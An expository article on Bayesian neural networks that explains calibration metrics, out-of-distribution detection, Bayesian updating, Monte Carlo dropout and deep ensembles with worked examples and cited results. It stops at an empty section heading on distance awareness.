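# Bayesian neural networks: calibration, out-of-distribution detection and the effect of updating

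## What is being claimed, and how it is measured

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. An ordinary network makes every prediction with one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over many settings of the weights, and settings that explain the training data well have more influence on the average. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995.

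The main attraction of a Bayesian neural network is a better indication of when a prediction may be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the network that detects obstacles has low confidence. Similarly, a diagnostic system should pass a doubtful case to a doctor. Neither safeguard works if the network is wrong with high confidence.

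Advocates of Bayesian neural networks claim that the predicted probabilities should match how often the predictions are right, that uncertainty should rise on inputs unlike the training data, and that the network should be able to take in new data without another round of training. Researchers measure these three properties differently, and success on one is weak evidence for the others.

### From logits to a predictive distribution

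A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of $K$ known classes. Its last layer outputs $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 but does not change the prediction, so two equally accurate networks can differ considerably in confidence. Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so a network trained only on animals will divide its probability among animals even when the photograph shows a teapot.

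Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that give the training labels a high probability. That probability, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, is the likelihood of the data $\mathcal{D}$. A large network has very many settings that fit the training data about equally well and make different predictions elsewhere, and ordinary training keeps one of them. The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data, and applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the training data have come in:

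$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

Suppose there were only two possible settings, A and B, with equal prior probability. If A gives the training labels a likelihood of 0.02 and B gives them 0.005, the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Now a new image arrives, for which A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. The averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. For a real network the sum becomes an integral over all settings of the weights, and the result is the predictive distribution:

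$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a modern network. It runs over millions of dimensions and has no closed form, and neither does the denominator in Bayes' rule. The posterior also has many separate regions of high probability, so a search that finds one of them misses the rest. The standard remedy is to draw $M$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior, or from something close to it, and average their outputs:

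$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

Drawing the samples takes the most computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior density and yields exact samples in the limit of a long run. They spread the computation over 512 Google TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They present the method as a research tool and do not suggest deploying it.

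Practical methods only approximate the true posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time, a deep ensemble averages several independently trained networks, and the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network. Almost every published result about "Bayesian neural networks" is therefore about an approximation. Izmailov and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score does not show that a method has come close to the true posterior.

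### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

No finite test set can verify this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$,

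$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

In a set of 100 predictions, 60 have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

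In this example the network is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one, but the absolute value hides the direction of these errors. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) drops the absolute value to get a signed ECE, accuracy minus confidence, which is negative when overconfidence predominates. Here it is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.04. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed version, so a value of zero does not guarantee calibration. The paper therefore reports both versions, though they were almost equal in size for most of its models, which erred in one direction for nearly all predictions.

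Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates of calibration error, such as the ECE, are biased, and that more test data does not necessarily remove the bias. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore deserve little weight, especially when they come from papers that use different bins.

Many studies also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average over test examples of $-\log p(\text{true label})$. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. That makes it hard to game, but it does not make it a measure of calibration alone. Let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction $f(X)$. The expected NLL then splits exactly in two:

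$$\text{NLL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities. It is large when the classifier fails to separate the classes. Three imaginary classifiers, facing two equally common classes, show the effect (in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give):

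| Classifier | ECE | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 for each class | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Confidence 0.9, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Confidence 0.99, right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The overconfident classifier in the last row has a better NLL than the perfectly calibrated one in the first row because it separates the classes. A Bayesian method that lowers NLL may have improved its calibration, accuracy or both, and we can't tell which from the NLL alone.

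The same split appears in real training runs. Guo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. During one stretch of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse, so the network was becoming both more accurate and more overconfident. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that NLL can also put too much emphasis on very small probabilities. One true label with a predicted probability of 0.0001 adds as much to the total as 87 labels with a probability of 0.9.

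### Changed inputs and unfamiliar ones

So far the test inputs have come from the same source as the training data. In practice, inputs often come from a different source. These inputs fall into two groups, and a model should behave differently on each.

Under distribution shift, the known classes still apply but the inputs look different, for example because the images are blurred, the lighting is new or the camera has changed. Machine-learning papers also call this covariate shift. Every input still has a correct label, so accuracy and ECE are still meaningful. Ovadia and colleagues say that confidence should ideally fall along with accuracy, so that a model calibrated on ordinary data stays calibrated as the shift grows.

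An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source unlike the training data, and usually none of the known classes applies to it, as with the teapot among the animals. When no class applies, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so there is no meaningful accuracy to compare with its confidence. Calibration as defined above then has no meaning, and we can require only that the classifier's uncertainty be high.

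The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs depends on the definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, draws it by label, so a blurry image of a dog still counts as in-distribution. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) notes that no universal mathematical definition exists. For its own purposes, it counts an input as OOD if it is improbable under the distribution of training inputs, so a badly blurred dog could qualify. The choice of definition affects how a method is judged. If uncertainty rises with blur as accuracy falls, the method is behaving well by the standard of calibration, but a test of how well it separates new classes from blurred dogs would count some of the same high uncertainty scores as false alarms.

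Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near and far. In the original *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ visibly in style or domain. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, photographs of other objects are near, and images of digits or textures are far. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from one near-OOD set because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

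ImageNet is hard to divide by meaning in this way because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of images from classes outside the 1,000, and the far-OOD group includes iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures. The benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, uses the same grouping. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet partly because the groups were defined by detector performance.

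### Scores for uncertainty

Detecting OOD inputs requires a score for each input that measures how uncertain the prediction is. A Bayesian network's sampled outputs give several such scores. The scores differ in which source of uncertainty they measure.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels. For example, a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, and more training data would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The training data leave several settings of the weights plausible, those settings give different answers, and more data could rule some of them out. An unfamiliar input should produce epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the division is a modelling convention, since changing the model or input features can move the same variability from one category to the other.

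The most common score is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the predictive distribution. It rises with uncertainty of either kind. The variance across samples measures how much the probability of a class changes from one sampled network to the next, and so responds only to disagreement. Mutual information also isolates disagreement, by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their average:

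$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Two sampled networks might output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the same image, while another two both output (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so a score that uses only the average cannot separate them. Each network in the first pair has an entropy of 0.33, which leaves a mutual information of 0.37. Each network in the second pair has an entropy of 0.69, which leaves 0. The variance of the first class's probability is 0.16 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Networks that agree on (0.5, 0.5) suggest that the image is ambiguous, whereas networks that are each confident of a different class suggest that the training data did not determine the class. Henning and colleagues therefore base OOD detection on disagreement alone, since entropy can also be high for inputs that are ambiguous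 but familiar.

Gillis and Trappenberg report an objection by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when the individual outputs are spread out. For example, two networks with outputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) predict opposite classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.02 nats. A poor detection result may therefore reflect the choice of score as much as the quality of the posterior.

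The usual summary of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, whichever uncertainty score is used. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three OOD images score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, there are nine pairs to compare. The OOD image at 0.3 scores higher than two of the familiar images, and the other two OOD images score higher than all three, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

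A detector in use also needs a cut-off, which the AUROC does not provide. In this example, flagging everything at 0.3 or above catches all three OOD images but also raises one false alarm among the three familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the false-alarm rate at the cut-off that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

### Why calibration and detection are separate properties

A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. With ten equally common classes, it gives each a probability of 0.1 and is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. It also gives every input the same uncertainty score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Ovadia and colleagues use this case to show that the ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold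 Queries* (2026) gives it as the reason calibration alone does not characterise the quality of a forecast.

Calibration can also change without affecting out-of-distribution detection, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a network with two classes, doubling the logits makes every prediction more confident but does not change how inputs rank by entropy. The AUROC for detection by entropy therefore stays the same, while calibration may become much worse.

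Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, find a deeper tension between the two aims. If a classifier has seen $n$ examples in some region of the input space, $s$ of them in class 1, the observed frequency $s/n$ is an unbiased estimate of the true one, as calibration requires. But after a single example of class 1, this estimate gives class 1 a probability of 1. A flat prior over the unknown frequency gives $(s+1)/(n+2)$ instead, which is 2/3 after that one example and 1/2 before any. The prior biases the estimate towards 1/2, which has a negligible effect when there are many examples and is useful when there are few. Calibration on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will behave in regions with no data, where its predictions depend mostly on the prior.

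The paper's experiments support this, testing six algorithms on synthetic two-class problems, including a neural network ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the deep-learning methods gave uncertainties that rose consistently away from the training data. The paper warns against generalising from only three datasets, but its point about measurement applies more widely. Calibration figures computed over a whole test set come overwhelmingly from familiar inputs, so a few confident errors on outliers barely change them.

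### Absorbing new data

The claim about new data follows from Bayes' rule itself. After training on $\mathcal{D}$, the network has a posterior. When new labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}$ arrive, that posterior can serve as the prior for the next step. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations*, write the general update rule as

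$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}) \propto p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \prod_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}} p(y \mid x, w)$$

The old data appear on the right-hand side only through the old posterior. If the examples are independent given the weights, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, so an exact update, which multiplies in the factors for the new data, gives the same posterior as starting again with all the data. Retraining on the old and new data together serves the same purpose but takes more computation. Training on the new data alone risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the network had learned before.

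Disagreement between networks matters for updating as well as for detection. The two pairs of networks described earlier have the same average prediction. If the networks in each pair start with equal weight and the true label turns out to be class 1, the posterior weights for the pair with outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) become 0.9 and 0.1, and the pair's probability of class 1 for that image rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The pair that agreed on (0.5, 0.5) keeps its equal weights, so its prediction stays at 0.5. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) makes the general point that tests that score one prediction at a time do not measure how well a network will adapt, because adaptation depends on how its predictions for different inputs vary together across the posterior.

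The guarantee covers only the exact posterior, and in practice everyone works with an approximation. One family of methods gives more weight to the sampled networks that predicted the new labels well, and another updates a Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights. Both carry errors from the old approximation into the new one. Kirsch and colleagues themselves concluded from initial experiments that such updating may not be feasible with current methods when the network has very many weights. An update also changes the predictive distribution for every input, including those unlike the new examples, so calibration and AUROC measured before the update may not hold afterwards.

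### Three views of what to expect

Researchers disagree about whether, and why, these claims should hold for a Bayesian network. One view relies on averaging. As Seligmann and colleagues describe it, the posterior includes all explanations compatible with the training data, those explanations will disagree on inputs far from the data, and the averaged confidence there will be low. On a second view, the network must first be distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) builds this in by constraining the hidden layers of a single network and changing its output layer.

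Henning and colleagues are sceptical, because detection by disagreement works only if the plausible networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and Bayes' rule does not ensure that they will. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends the doubt to detectors built on ordinary classifiers, arguing that the problem is misspecified and that some of these detectors' errors are irreducible. The two views differ most clearly on whether better inference would improve detection. A closer approximation to the posterior should help if averaging is what counts, but on the sceptical view it need not, because the exact posterior may itself be confident far from the data.

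## The case for averaging over networks

Proponents favour averaging because many networks fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on other inputs, where training has not pushed them to agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of simulated car-bumper impacts, gives the proponents' view that these differences reflect "genuine ambiguity in what the training data can determine".

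Averaging turns this disagreement into lower confidence. If network $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{m,k}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average confidence of the networks. They are equal only if every network has the same top class. Suppose three networks sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and each gives its top class a probability of 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. If the top class is "cat" for all three, the averaged prediction also has a confidence of 0.96. If each network has a different top class, the averaged probability of every class is one third. The averaged prediction can therefore have low confidence on an input for which every network has high confidence.

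Averaging requires multiple networks that fit the data well but can differ in their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout draws them from one trained network, and a deep ensemble trains them separately.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. For each training example, the algorithm keeps each unit with probability $p$ and sets the outputs of the others to zero. It then computes the loss with the remaining units and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After training, practitioners normally switch all the units back on and multiply the weights by $p$ to compensate, so the network gives a single fixed prediction for each input.

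Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropping units at random when the network makes predictions. For a new input, the program draws a set of units to drop, runs the network, records the output, and repeats this $T$ times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their scatter measures the uncertainty. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) used 1,000 passes to draw their figures but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The method works on any network that already uses dropout, with no further training.

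On its face, the scatter is only noise that the method itself injects. Gal and Ghahramani argued that it approximates Bayesian uncertainty in a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a covariance function sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A deep one feeds the output of each process into the next. For a network whose units apply the non-linearity $\sigma$, the matching covariance function is

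$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\,dw\,db$$

Replacing this integral with a finite number of random draws of $w$ and $b$ turns each layer of the process into a layer of hidden units with random weights. Inference about functions then becomes inference about weight matrices, whose posterior is intractable. Gal and Ghahramani approximate it with a simpler distribution $q$, in which the weight matrix of layer $i$ is

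$$W_i = M_i\,\text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Training adjusts the fixed matrix $M_i$. Each draw of $z_i$ sets random columns of it to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the units that feed those columns. The best $q$ is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior, and finding it means minimising

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(W)\,\log p(y_n \mid x_n, W)\,dW + \text{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)$$

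A single random draw per example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and that estimate is the ordinary training loss with dropout on. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as weight decay, which most practitioners already use. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted $q$, and each random pass uses weights drawn from $q$. The derivation shows only that training fits the closest distribution of this restricted form, so $q$ may still be far from the posterior.

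Early results were encouraging. On about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, a standard dropout network extrapolated to a nonsensical value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout gave a similarly wrong prediction but with a wide uncertainty band, which kept growing away from the data with rectified linear units and levelled off with tanh units. On each of ten regression datasets, Monte Carlo dropout had a better test likelihood than two earlier Bayesian methods.

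Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread depends on the chosen dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulate. A small calculation supports his objection. Suppose a network estimates one quantity from $N$ measurements that average 10, by summing the outputs of 100 identical units, each with its own weight. Training with squared error and dropout, and without weight decay, sets every weight to $10/(100p + 1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. The standard deviation across random passes is then 0.33 for a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.50 for a rate of 0.2, whatever the value of $N$. With a flat prior and measurement noise of 1, the exact posterior would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000.

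Gal and Ghahramani reported that tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty after training on the carbon dioxide data, but the calculation shows that this cannot hold in general. A better reply is to learn the rate, and Gillis and Trappenberg list later methods that fit the dropout distribution to the data. In the objective above, the first term sums over all $N$ examples, so the penalty for a needlessly wide spread grows with the data, while the second term's reward for randomness does not. The best rate therefore falls as data accumulate, and the spread falls with it. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe a limitation that learning the rate does not remove. All the random sub-networks come from one set of trained weights and stay close to one solution.

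### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to get networks with different solutions is to train several separately. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method that most later work follows. $M$ networks of the same design start from different random weights, each trains on the whole dataset in its own random order with a proper scoring rule such as NLL, and their probabilities are averaged. They suggested five networks as a default. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, as is usual with decision trees, but this made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random starts already made the networks differ enough.

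For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the $\mu_m$, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

The first part is the noise that the networks predict on average, and the second is their disagreement.

In the original experiments, now a decade old, a single network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959 on ImageNet. Averaging five networks reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and averaging ten reduced them to 18.7% and 0.789, so almost nine tenths of the improvement in NLL came from going from one network to five. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown images of letters. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the letters rose with each added network, much faster than it rose for Monte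 Carlo dropout with more passes. Dropout remained highly confident about some letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The regression results are harder to interpret. On eight of the ten datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, the ensemble had a lower NLL than dropout's published figure, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. Its typical error was larger than dropout's on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed the larger errors to training for NLL instead of squared error. Their networks also predicted a separate noise level for each input, whereas the dropout networks used one for the whole dataset, so the gain in NLL does not all come from averaging.

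### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is the true one and gradually concentrates on it as data come in. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which should work better when no single network is right.

Others saw the ensemble as a better approximation to the posterior than the methods usually called Bayesian. Gillis and Trappenberg report evidence from Fort and colleagues that separately trained networks reach different modes, regions of well-fitting weights separated by poorly fitting ones, while common Bayesian approximations spread out around one mode. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, summarise the argument that Wilson and Izmailov based on this evidence in 2020. With the usual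 priors, most of the posterior should lie near the weights that fit the data best, so a few such settings can serve as rough samples. A few settings from separate modes may therefore give a better average than many from around one mode.

However, nothing in the way an ensemble is trained makes its members' spread match the posterior's. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, trained 50 networks to fit a noisy sine curve. When the networks had no hidden layer, the loss had a single minimum, so all 50 learned the same straight line. The ensemble therefore showed no uncertainty, although a Bayesian treatment of the same model would have left the line's position uncertain. They conclude that the members disagree because of random starts and training order, and that neither the data nor a prior tunes this disagreement. *Bayesian Neural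 Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) likewise calls the ensemble's variance a practical but heuristic measure.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues claim the opposite, that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging, provided that the prior is chosen using the data, a method called empirical Bayes. Among all possible priors, those that make the training data most probable put all their mass on weights with the maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the same at all those weights, so the posterior equals the prior. If every ensemble member has reached the maximum likelihood, a uniform distribution over the members is one such prior, and the average of their predictions is an exact predictive distribution.

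The proof is correct, but a prior with all its mass on one best-fitting network satisfies the same conditions, so an ordinary network is "exactly Bayesian" in the same sense. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not identify which of the optimal priors gives the best uncertainty, and that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. Whether or not it is called Bayesian, an ensemble is in practice a handful of good point estimates with equal weights, and how well it represents uncertainty depends on how its members differ.

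### Why the members must differ

Different weights are not enough. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights and leaves every prediction the same. What counts is a difference in the functions the networks compute, and the Brier score makes the benefit exact. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. For any set of networks,

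$$\text{average Brier score of the members} - \text{Brier score of their average} = \text{variance of their predictions}$$

where the variance is summed over classes. Suppose that two networks give the true one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. Their averaged prediction, 0.7, scores 0.18, and the gain of 0.08 equals the variance. Networks that always agree gain nothing from averaging, however many there are.

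BatchEnsemble shows what happens when a cheaper method fails to produce such differences. It keeps one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives member $i$ two small vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, which rescale the matrix's rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, four separate networks need 1,048,576 numbers and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with the alternatives in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026), using a standard image network (ResNet-18) and five random seeds. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on its test set, on CIFAR-10-C (heavily corrupted versions of the same images) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Every averaging method used four members or passes.

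| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, SVHN | Disagreement, SVHN | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 | – | 11.17m | 15 min |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.122 | 11.17m | 18 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.277 | 44.71m | 75 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.010 | 11.22m | 61 min |

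Disagreement here means mutual information, which is close to zero for BatchEnsemble. Its other results are close to those of the single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members made nearly identical predictions and had nearly parallel weight vectors. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported stronger results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute largely to wider, deeper networks and longer training, so the finding may not carry over to larger models. Dropout's passes disagreed noticeably, and it was better calibrated than the single network but no better at detecting house numbers.

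Shared training history also reduces diversity. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models together up to some point, then separately on differently ordered data. They measured diversity by how much pooling the predictions lowered the loss. According to their fitted curve, models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the diversity of fully independent ones.

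### Would one larger network do as well?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) accepts that an ensemble performs better than its individual members, but argues that a single larger network can match the ensemble in uncertainty estimation as well as accuracy.

Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into the variance between members and the average of each member's own uncertainty. If disagreement gives a separate warning about changed inputs, the variance should be higher on those inputs even when the average single-network uncertainty is the same. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Variance rose on the changed inputs, but among cases with equal single-network uncertainty, the difference was a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The members disagreed more because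 each was less certain. The extra variance did appear when they ran exact Bayesian inference on a simpler problem, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. They also plotted performance on changed data against performance on ordinary data for many models, and ensembles fell on the same trend as single networks. Ensembles with mixed architectures and Monte Carlo dropout did no better.

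These tests used distribution shift, so they provide less evidence about inputs from new classes, such as the letters in the original ensemble experiments. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

Later replies come mostly from language modelling, where the question is how to use a fixed budget. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that when the amount of data is fixed, adding ensemble members leads to a lower limiting loss than enlarging one model. But *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found in simulations that the better option depended on the permitted model widths and ensemble sizes. Ensembles won at large budgets when the single model's width was capped. When much wider models were allowed and ensembles were capped at 32 members, the widest single model beat ensembles of narrower ones.

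Ravanbakhsh and colleagues address Abe and colleagues most directly. They divide a model's avoidable loss into the part that pooling an ensemble removes and the part that remains because all the members share the same errors. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters reduce the part removed by pooling by about 31% and the shared part by about 42%. Pooling therefore removes a growing share of the avoidable loss, and ensembles should eventually overtake single models of the same total size. So far, the larger single model has usually had the lower loss at equal budgets, though ensembles had the lower loss in some tests on specialised text such as music notation and chess games.

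They also found that, for the larger public models, disagreement between ensemble members was a better predictor of where a model's avoidable loss was high than a single model's entropy. This is some evidence that an ensemble contains information about uncertainty that one network's confidence lacks, although the measurement depends on using another, stronger model as the reference. Abe and colleagues' finding still holds for the image classifiers they tested.

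### What averaging costs

Most of the difference in the resources the two methods need comes from training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that an ensemble's training time and storage grow in proportion to the number of members, while dropout needs one training run and one set of weights. Zamyatin and colleagues report that their ensemble had four times the parameters of a single network and took five times as long to train, while dropout added only three minutes of training. BatchEnsemble saved memory but little training time, because in their set-up every member had to process every example.

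The difference in computation mostly disappears at prediction time. Four ensemble members or four dropout passes take about four times the computation of one ordinary prediction. Enough parallel hardware can remove the extra delay in both cases, but the ensemble must also keep all its networks in memory. Where memory is short, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble, which means training one smaller network to reproduce its predictions. A network that learns only the averaged probabilities needs less computation and memory, but it has no separate members whose disagreement can be measured or whose weights can be updated with new data.

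## The case for distance awareness

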